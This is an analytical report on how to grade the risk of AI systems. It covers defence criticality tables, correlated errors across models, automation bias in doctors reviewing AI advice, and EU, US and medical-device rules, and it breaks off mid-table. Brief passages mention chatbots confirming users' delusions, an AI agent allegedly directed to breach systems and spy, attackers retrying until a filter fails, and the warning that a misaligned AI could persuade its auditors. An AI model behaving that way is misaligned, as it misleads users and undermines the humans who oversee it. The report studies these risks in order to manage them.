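In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They found that 0.076% had severe "reality distortion potential", which includes confirming a user's delusions or making up information. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. These figures measure potential harm; signs that a user had actually come to hold or act on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. The defence scale has no grade for a false belief. On Khlaaf and colleagues' scale, one such conversation would probably be in the second-lowest grade and a day's worth would be critical.

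Engineers could instead grade all the harm a fault is likely to do before someone finds and fixes it. The department defines a mishap as "an event or series of events", which probably means a chain of causes but could also cover repeated harm from one fault. The grade would then depend on how soon someone notices the fault, and small errors are easy to overlook. Udinmwen's coding assistant repeated its error in ten sessions. Corvin (2026) reports in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* that coding agents posted more than 13,000 screenshots, about 38 per company, in public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features.

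### The same error in every copy

If mistakes occur at a steady ten a day, the owner at least has a chance to fix the fault early. But copies of a model can also fail all at once, for instance after a bad update.

Suppose 10,000 companies each run a copy of an agent, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of losing $50,000. Together, the companies lose an average of $50,000 a day, whether or not the failures are linked. If the copies fail independently, more than five will fail on the same day only about once in four and a half years. If they always fail together, they will fail about once in 27 years, and the companies will lose $500 million that day. Each company would still grade the loss as negligible, because its own share is only $50,000.

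Insurers worry about this more than about single large losses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from a shared upstream failure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a report he co-wrote, which includes a scenario with about $100 billion in direct losses. The scenario is not a forecast, but its losses are ten thousand times the amount above which the defence scale treats all losses alike.

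Buying models from different developers protects against shared errors less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, versus the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore warns against judging a system's diversity by its number of providers.

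This matters for control category 3, which requires several independent protections. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 programs written to the same specification by various coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Redundancy helped, but engineers who assumed independent failures would have overestimated how much.

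Shared errors also make a refusal more serious. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, while random rankings would have shut out 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Not all of that gap is unfair, because the employers were filling the same job and some applicants may have been unsuitable for it. But applying elsewhere is little help to a misjudged applicant if the next employer's model makes the same mistake.

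### When every role could end in catastrophe

Engineers can also rate too many functions as catastrophic. Suppose an agent can write software, persuade people and operate accounts. Even if its only job is to book meeting rooms, someone can imagine it getting into the building's controls and disabling the fire alarms. If engineers accept every such story, they will rate all the agent's functions as catastrophic, and the index will depend only on the control category.

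The defence procedure partly guards against this because engineers must start from an identified hazard. They would have to say which account and which sequence of actions connect room booking to the fire alarms. If the agent's credentials don't give it access to the building's controls and no other route exists, the engineers can grade the function by the harm that remains. This analysis becomes less reliable as agents improve, because a capable agent may find a route the engineers didn't list.

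An extra grade above catastrophic would at least distinguish one death from a thousand. The department advises that any altered version of the table should require at least as much work as the original. A programme could therefore add a column for mass casualties, with extra tasks, but could not offset those tasks by cutting work from the present catastrophic column.

### The case against risk tables

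Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, criticised tables that combine the frequency of a harm with its severity, and named an earlier edition of the defence standard as one reason for their popularity. He found that a typical table can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller risk the higher one. The current defence table for hardware risk can do this too, using the example probabilities in the standard's appendix:

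| Hazard | Loss | Probability | Expected loss | Risk level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $9 million (critical) | 9 in 10,000 (remote) | $8,100 | Medium |
| B | $10 million (catastrophic) | 2 in a million (remote) | $20 | Serious |

Hazard A has about 400 times the expected loss of hazard B, but a lower rating.

Cox showed that such tables can do worse than random guessing when the more frequent harms are the less severe ones. The blog Eight to Late (2009), in explaining the argument, points out that this combination is quite common. AI agents probably fit the pattern too, since they make many small mistakes and few disastrous ones.

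Another objection is that people treat ordered labels as quantities. Severity grades 1 and 2 show which harm is worse but not by how much, so averaging or multiplying them has no clear meaning. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the labels with numerical ranges and probability distributions. For software, that would require the failure probabilities that the defence scheme was designed to avoid.

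The Department of Defense can reply that its criticality table only allocates effort and does not measure risk. Engineers look up a cell in the table and do not multiply the labels. This is a good answer to the complaint about arithmetic but a weaker one to Cox's argument that categories cannot allocate resources effectively, because engineers' time is a resource. The index also becomes a risk level if a programme leaves the work the table assigns unfinished, so a function that runs ten times a year gets the same risk level as one that runs ten million times a day.

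### The ARC framework

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* combines autonomy with a longer list of factors. A company records its agent's type and basic properties, then picks an autonomy level from Feng and colleagues' five user roles. It also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Some of these concern authority, such as the actions the agent may take and the systems it can reach. Others are closer to severity, such as data sensitivity, reversibility and "blast radius" (how widely a failure could spread).

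An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or is at autonomy level 5. It is medium-risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and autonomy levels 3 and 4 can raise a borderline case from low to medium. It is low-risk only if it scores 1 on every dimension. The average never affects the result, because an average of 1.5 requires a score of at least 2 on some dimension, which already makes the agent at least medium-risk.

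Low-risk agents need controls such as documentation and audit logs. Medium-risk agents also need measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring, while high-risk ones need outside validation and reports to regulators, and perhaps the board's approval. ARC's designers scored seven typical agents:

| Agent | Autonomy level | Average score | Dimensions scoring 3 | Risk tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
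| Autonomous agent | 5 | 2.33 | 4 | High |
| Tool-using agent | 3 | 2.08 | 2 | High |
| Physical agent | 5 | 1.92 | 4 | High |
| Decision support | 1–2 | 1.42 | 1 | High |
| Payment and purchasing agent | 3 | 1.25 | 0 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 1–2 | 1.17 | 0 | Medium |
| Code autocomplete | 1 | 1.17 | 0 | Medium |

Four of the seven agents are high-risk and none is low-risk. A score of 3 on any of the twelve dimensions makes an agent high-risk, so many agents are likely to be rated that way. If each dimension had an independent one in ten chance of scoring 3, 72% of agents would be high-risk. The designers accept that some people will find this too restrictive, but they argue that no number of low scores should offset a high one.

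The drawback of that rule is that a low level of authority or severity no longer offsets a high level of the other. The decision support system is high-risk solely because it handles regulated data, even though it only advises. In the defence table, by contrast, software that only informs a decision has an index of 3 even where the possible harm is catastrophic.

The payment agent's score also looks wrong. The designers describe the agent as executing payments, but it gets 1 for action authority, which the scoring guide reserves for agents that only read or advise. Full authority to execute transactions scores 3, and using that score would be enough to make the agent high-risk. All seven profiles are hypothetical, and the designers report no trial on real agents. They acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently, one of Cox's complaints about risk tables.

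### Why misuse fits badly

The defence definition requires a mishap to be unintentional but doesn't specify whose intention counts, and people also use AI agents to do harm on purpose. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a case in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. Those affected may suffer as much as they would from an accidental leak, but if an attacker directed the agent, it did what its user wanted. Sometimes the developer and the user intend different things. ARC's designers cite Anthropic's disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Anthropic's coding agent into spying on about 30 targets.

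Attackers also defeat safeguards in ways that accidents do not. A filter that fails one time in a thousand may be good enough against honest mistakes, but an attacker who can make 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Attackers can even disable two safeguards that would almost never fail together by chance.

The control category is a poor guide to misuse because the person may hold all the authority. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent controls no hardware and at most informs its user's decisions, so the table gives it an index of 3 or one of lower priority, even though people could die.

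Khlaaf and colleagues graded misuse in a table designed for accidents. They rated the use of Codex by hostile states to build weapons as catastrophic but improbable, because the model could handle only narrow programming tasks. That estimate becomes outdated as models improve. In Ron and colleagues' experiment four years later, coding agents wrote 69 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and 48 passed the acceptance test. Khlaaf and colleagues also lowered the severity by two grades to account for controls such as limits on how often people can use the model. Such limits may make a weapon harder to build, but not less deadly. A company could instead grade misuse separately from accidents, by how much the model would help a hostile user and how easily that user could get access.

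## When people follow AI advice as if it were a command

Suppose a hospital uses software to calculate doses of a blood thinner. An overdose can make a patient bleed to death, so the severity is catastrophic. If the software sets the infusion pump itself and nobody can catch a mistake in time, the function is in control category 1 and its criticality index is 1. If the software only displays the dose and a doctor enters it into the pump, the function is classed as influential (category 4) and its index is 3. At that index, engineers no longer have to analyse the design or the code, even though the calculation is the same in both versions.

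The lower category is reasonable if the doctor has an independent idea of the right dose and would notice a wrong one. If the doctor types in whatever appears on the screen, the second version differs from the first only by a few keystrokes. The Department of Defense's definition of category 4 does not depend on how often operators catch the software's mistakes.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

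Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss problems it doesn't flag. A doctor makes a commission error by ordering ten times the right dose because the software suggested it, and an omission error by overlooking a dangerous combination of drugs because no alert appeared.

Omission errors can change a function's category even if the software stays the same. Alerts about dangerous drug combinations count as influential as long as doctors also check for those combinations themselves. If doctors stop checking because the alerts are usually right, one missing alert is enough to harm a patient. The alerts then belong in category 2, like a cockpit warning that the pilot depends on.

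Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey combined studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to limited attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). People were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot to think about. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues systematically reviewed research, mostly on software that advises doctors, and documented how often the bias occurs and what makes it better or worse. A later review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, so improving the software can weaken the human check on it.

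*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in breast screening. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, which shows that long experience gives only partial protection. Few real products would go from a perfect record to a 30% error rate, so these figures don't predict what would happen in a clinic.

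### Doctors with language models

Newer experiments use language models, which can give a wrong answer in fluent and confident prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the model's own recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

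In one trial, physicians with unaltered AI advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for physicians whose advice contained errors in half of their cases. The adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points, so the drop in the cases with errors may have been about twice as large. Both groups received advice, so the trial can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy below what they achieved without advice.

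Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what makes doctors yield to AI advice. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 written questions alone. They then saw the answers and cited sources of an AI system called CORA, and could change their own answers. The advice raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases.

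Most of those reversals came when the physician thought that one of the cited sources supported CORA's answer. Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no such support, but in only 8 of 23 when they did. The gap is wide, though the numbers are small. The physicians read the evidence, as careful reviewers should, but CORA had selected it.

### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment closer to the defence scheme's subject. They showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries and gave them seven or ten seconds to say whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described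 its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the recommendation came from the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Some familiarity with AI thus seems to make people more compliant than none. When the source was still in testing, participants switched more often for the AI than for the human analyst. Some of the recommendations were right, so not every switch was a mistake.

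Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. To measure automation bias, they used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The experiment tested only commission errors, since participants had no chance to correct an answer when they received no recommendation.

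### Advisers that can argue

Unlike an alarm that a pilot ignores, a language model can keep giving reasons until its user agrees. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive models are in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In one, AI models competed with 56 elite debaters to change people's minds about British policy questions. The debaters chose the questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

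The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The models were trying to persuade people on matters of opinion, so the experiments don't show how often people would accept a wrong dose or a wrong target. They do suggest that a reviewer with half a minute to check a 300-word argument is at a disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an AI system with the wrong goals could use persuasion on its auditors.

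### How much harm gets through

A simple formula shows what a reviewer contributes to safety. If e is the share of cases in which the adviser is wrong, and m is the chance that the reviewer misses the error when there is one, then:

chance that harm gets through = e × m

A reviewer who accepts all advice has an m of 1, so harm gets through as often as it would if the software acted alone.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, provide the numbers for a worked example. Thirteen family doctors in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases the researchers had chosen to be difficult. In 140 of the 260 consultations, the doctors could see an AI assistant's suggested diagnoses while they talked. The assistant was wrong in 51 of these, and in 29 of the 51 the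 doctor's first diagnosis matched its error:

e = 51/140 = 0.364
m = 29/51 = 0.569
e × m = 0.207

In about one consultation in five, therefore, the doctor ranked the assistant's wrong suggestion first. The assistant still helped on balance, since doctors who saw its suggestions had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% for those who did not.

The assistant also ran in the background of the other 120 consultations, where the doctors couldn't see it. It was wrong in 47 of them, and the doctors independently reached the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of those, or 40%. The difference between 57% and 40% could be due to chance. Even without the assistant, the doctors would probably have made many of the errors that got through, because the same symptoms led both to the wrong diagnosis. A reviewer can therefore be a poor safeguard even without automation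 bias. Anyone who estimates m from a doctor's record on ordinary cases will get too low a figure, because the cases that matter are the ones the software gets wrong.

Much better results are possible. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the researchers counted 12 in which a pathologist adopted its error and did worse as a result. That makes e about 2.3% and m about 10%, so adopting the AI's errors worsened only 0.2% of readings.

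| Reviewers | Task | Share of AI errors that they followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Family doctors (Cusacovich and colleagues) | Diagnose simulated patients | 57% |
| Dermatology physicians (Chanda and colleagues) | Answer written questions | 35% |
| Young civilians (Kahn and colleagues) | Identify aircraft | 18% |
| Pathologists (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*) | Read lung samples | 10% |
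| Military cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | Identify aircraft | 8% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the family doctors' figure includes mistakes they would have made alone, while the dermatology figure covers only physicians who had first answered correctly. Even so, a range from 8% to 57% is too wide for a scheme to treat all human reviewers as equally effective.

### When people should defer

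People also reject good advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion. It was more common than automation bias in the aircraft experiment. Of the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a cadet's first answer, 44.4% ended with the cadet rejecting correct advice and 3.9% with the cadet following wrong advice. (The 3.9% is lower than the figures above for wrong advice because it is a share of all disagreements, including those in which the AI was right.) Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's Aegis combat system.

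Doctors also ignore good advice from AI. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes an AI adviser in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinicians ignored many beneficial recommendations after unsuitable ones had made them lose confidence in the tool. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found no significant improvement in physicians' diagnostic reasoning when they could use GPT-4, although the model did well by itself.

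Disagreeing with the software can also make things worse. In the 140 consultations where doctors in Cusacovich and colleagues' study saw advice, their first diagnosis departed from a correct suggestion 16 times and from a wrong one 22 times. Judging by the study's totals, they found the right diagnosis in only about six of those 22. If so, they would have done better to accept every suggestion, although the study found no statistically significant difference between assisted doctors and the software alone.

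The case for deference is stronger when the software is much better than its reviewer. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was right in 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Hospitals would normally send the hardest cases to specialists, who might have done better. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not measure patient outcomes.

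Suppose one of these physicians disagrees with the system on a very hard case, and one of the two is right. If their errors are independent, the chances are:

system right, physician wrong: 0.83 × 0.64 = 0.53
system wrong, physician right: 0.17 × 0.36 = 0.06

The system is right about nine times in ten. If the same cases tend to be hard for both the system and the physician, the odds favour the system even more. The physician is therefore sensible to defer unless they have information about the patient that the system lacks.

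But a physician who always defers has an m of 1, and the software is in effect making the diagnosis. Patients are better off, since 17% of diagnoses are wrong instead of 64%, but all the system's errors get through. A hospital may have good reason to tell its doctors to accept the software's diagnosis, but it can't then use their involvement to justify testing the software less. If doctors defer, patients' safety depends on e, and the hospital needs more evidence that e is low.

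Index 3 still requires in-depth safety testing, so the hospital would have some of that evidence. But software whose errors nobody will catch belongs in category 1, with an index of 1 if a wrong diagnosis can kill.

### What a reviewer needs

*From model failure to system harm* cites research arguing that a clinician who is present provides oversight only if they also have relevant knowledge, room to think, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. So a reviewer justifies a lower control category only if they have time, independent information, skill and the power to refuse.

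In the hospital with the dosing software, a doctor who enters one dose at a bedside probably has time to think about it, but one who must confirm sixty doses before the morning round does not and is likely to approve them out of habit. Doctors also need more time when the advice is a page of reasons than when it is a number, because the page takes longer to check.

The doctor should be able to read the patient's weight and kidney results in the original records. If the software misreads the weight when it summarizes those records, its summary and its dose will both be wrong, but they will match. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had a similar problem when CORA supplied both the answer and the sources.

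Skill means being able to do the task, or at least to recognize a bad answer. The trial in Pakistan suggests that a general course on AI is no substitute. Whether someone is skilled enough also depends on the software and the kind of error. A doctor who can spot a tenfold overdose is a useful check on gross errors, even if the software usually picks better doses than the doctor would, but may not notice a dose that is 20% too high. The hospital could then claim the lower category for gross errors but not for smaller ones.

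Doctors must also be able to enter a different dose without penalty. If they can accept the recommended dose with one click but have to write a justification every time they disagree, the hospital is discouraging disagreement. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, the organization has made the mistake, and choosing more sceptical staff won't correct it.

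If the doctors lack any of these, the hospital can add protection that doesn't depend on them. A pump with its own maximum dose, which the dosing software can't change, would stop a tenfold overdose even when everyone is exhausted.

### Designs that help, and how to test them

Explanations have a poor record of preventing blind trust in AI advice. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations themselves contained errors.

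The format of the advice may matter too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats in radiology. Physicians who saw the model's standard answer were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than physicians without advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but neither difference was statistically significant.

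Designs that make people check for themselves have better support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt users to question the output and verify it independently. People also defer more when checking is harder, so the hospital could display the original kidney results beside the suggested dose. *From model failure to system harm* also lists selectively withholding recommendations as a way to reduce the bias. Making advice shorter and slower might help too, since that is how Hackenburg and colleagues' AI lost its advantage, but they did not test this on reviewers.

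The hospital could also ask doctors to enter their own dose before they see the software's. This would record what each doctor would have done alone, so the hospital could see who changed a right dose to a wrong one. It doesn't guarantee that doctors will stick to their first answer. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, and many still abandoned correct answers.

To measure m directly, the hospital can plant errors in the advice and count how many the doctors catch, with a pharmacist ready to stop any they miss. By the usual rule of thumb, if the doctors catch all of 30 representative planted errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten. The planted errors need to resemble the software's real ones, including the plausible ones, because a test made up of absurd doses would overstate how well the doctors catch errors. Doctors may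 also pay closer attention when they know they are being tested, so the hospital should keep planting errors, unannounced, for as long as it relies on their checks.

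## How laws separate advising from deciding

A hospital can measure how often its doctors catch bad advice, but a regulator often has to classify the software before any doctor has used it. Some civil rules classify software by its formal role, meaning the job its maker or owner says it does, and others by actual reliance, meaning how closely people follow its output in practice. Suppose a bank tells its loan officers to "consider" a credit score, but they refuse everyone with a low one. The score is advice by its formal role but a decision by actual reliance. The defence scheme's influential category is based on formal role.

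### Grading medical software by the use of its information

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that writes common guidance, has a table much like the defence one. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) crosses the seriousness of the patient's condition with the significance of the software's information:

| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
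| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV is the highest. According to the legal news site JD Supra, software "informs" when it lists treatment options or gathers relevant data, and "drives" when it detects early signs of disease or helps a clinician diagnose or treat a patient. In the first column, the software's output is itself the diagnosis or treatment.

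The table follows a simple formula. If r is the number of columns to the right of "treat or diagnose", and c is the number of rows below "critical", then:

category = 4 − r − c, with a minimum of 1

Lowering the software's role by one step therefore lowers its category as much as lowering the seriousness of the condition by one step. A maker of software for a critical condition can move from category IV to III by presenting its product as an aid to diagnosis. The defence table is stricter when someone could die, because the first step down in authority then leaves the classification unchanged.

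The forum calls its table a "possible framework". The table assigns a category without passing or failing anything, and each country's regulator decides how much evidence that category requires. IMDRF (2025) still uses the table as a starting point and adds a longer list of software features for developers to describe, with examples of the related risks.

### Whether a clinician can check the recommendation

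In 2016, the US Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies this exclusion. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. The fourth is that the maker must intend the software to let a health professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software. If the software fails any of the criteria, the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

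The statutory wording, quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, makes this a test of intention, so a maker doesn't lose the exclusion just because doctors never open the explanation. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its label state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe plainly how the maker developed and validated the algorithm. That information helps a diligent doctor check a recommendation, but it isn't evidence that doctors actually check.

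The FDA also considers how much time a clinician has. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that software for time-critical decisions may now fail the fourth criterion, because a clinician may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation in time. The FDA previously dealt with urgency under the third criterion, and it still hasn't defined "time-critical". Even so, urgency is sensible to consider, because a regulator can tell in advance that a decision has to be made in two minutes, but not how attentive the person making it will be.

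The FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from three weeks earlier. Software outside the device rules previously had to offer a list of options, which at least required the doctor to choose. The FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate.

### Systems that only prepare a decision

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and prioritising emergency patients. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must fit at least one of four descriptions, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates with examples:

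- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade each child is applying for.
- It improves work that a person has finished, such as by flagging contradictions in it.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's marking, and does not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, such as by giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions.

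A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their health, reliability or economic situation, so most systems that score individuals are excluded.

The European Commission reads the four descriptions narrowly. Software may sort a visa applicant's documents into fixed folders, but it loses the exemption if it labels the documents "useful" or "less useful". Software that recommends an outcome in a particular case goes beyond preparation, even if an official has the final say. The Commission also states that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whereas the defence scheme can reduce the required work because a human check is in place.

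Two examples in the draft are less consistent. The Commission exempts software that interprets wildfire and flood data to help commanders position firefighters in advance, partly because human analysts and the commander will evaluate its output. But it treats software that clearly recommends how to allocate firefighters as high-risk, even though people make the final decision there too. A developer might be able to change how its software is classified by rewording the text on the screen.

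None of the high-risk duties apply to an exempt system, however severe the possible harm. The defence scheme, by contrast, still requires analysis and testing of influential software when an error could kill someone.

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not change the wording of Article 6(3). The Commission's guidelines are not binding. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but none appears to have come out by early December.

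### When a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. On a formal reading, the German credit agency SCHUFA made no such decisions, because it calculated scores and banks decided whether to lend.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that reading in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on a finding, quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, that banks refused applicants with low scores "in almost all cases".

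The court also wanted to close a gap in protection, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision that affects them. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the applicant would have to ask the bank, which may not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The CJEU interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't object, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. A company that produces scores therefore needs one of the exceptions, which cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The CJEU sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided an exception for SCHUFA. The CJEU's interpretation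 of Article 22 still stands, although the EU has been considering a separate proposal to simplify its data rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

Under this test, the same score can be a decision at a bank that rejects every low scorer and advice at a bank that reviews each one. This accurately reflects the score's role at each bank, but it makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how its customers use the score, which SCHUFA may not know.

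The US government uses a similar test for its own agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on matters such as civil rights. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, applies the test to recruitment. If an AI model ranks 500 applicants and a manager interviews the top 20, the manager chooses whom to hire, but the ranking is surely the principal basis for rejecting the other 480.

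An agency with high-impact AI must follow minimum practices, such as testing before deployment. If the AI doesn't perform well enough, the agency must stop using it until it complies, and OMB requires the agency to abandon it if its risks can't be properly mitigated. The memorandum's single "high-impact" category replaced separate ones for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety, according to Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines*.

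### One triage score under five rules

Suppose an emergency department uses software that assigns each new patient a priority from 1 to 5 based on symptoms, pulse and blood pressure. A nurse confirms or changes the priority. If it is too low, someone having a heart attack could die in the waiting room.

In the IMDRF table, the score counts as driving clinical management because it determines what happens to the patient next. The condition can be critical, so the software is in category III. In the United States, the FDA would probably regulate the software as a medical device, since a nurse with a crowded waiting room has little time to review the basis for each score.

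The software is high-risk under the EU AI Act by one of two routes. If it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, it falls under the product rules, where the Article 6(3) exemption does not apply. If it is not, Annex III covers it as an emergency triage system. The exemption would not help the maker there, because the software evaluates each patient and is probably profiling them by their health. A screen that showed only patients' locations and temperatures would have a much better case for exemption. The Commission exempts a similar display for disaster sites.

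Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on how the nurses use the software's score. A long wait surely affects a patient significantly if they could die because of it. If the nurses reassess everyone, they are making the decisions. If they accept nearly every score, the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment suggests that the score is the decision, although that case concerned a score that one company passed to another. The hospital would then need an exception, and because the software uses health data, that exception would have to rest on explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. A patient who arrives unconscious can't consent, so the hospital would need such a law to cover them.

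The American federal test applies only if a federal agency runs the hospital, as the Department of Veterans Affairs does for former soldiers. This table compares a department whose nurses check the scores with one whose nurses don't:

| Rule | Nurses reassess every patient | Nurses accept nearly every score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMDRF table | Category III | Category III |
| FDA guidance | Probably a medical device | Probably a medical device |
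| AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |
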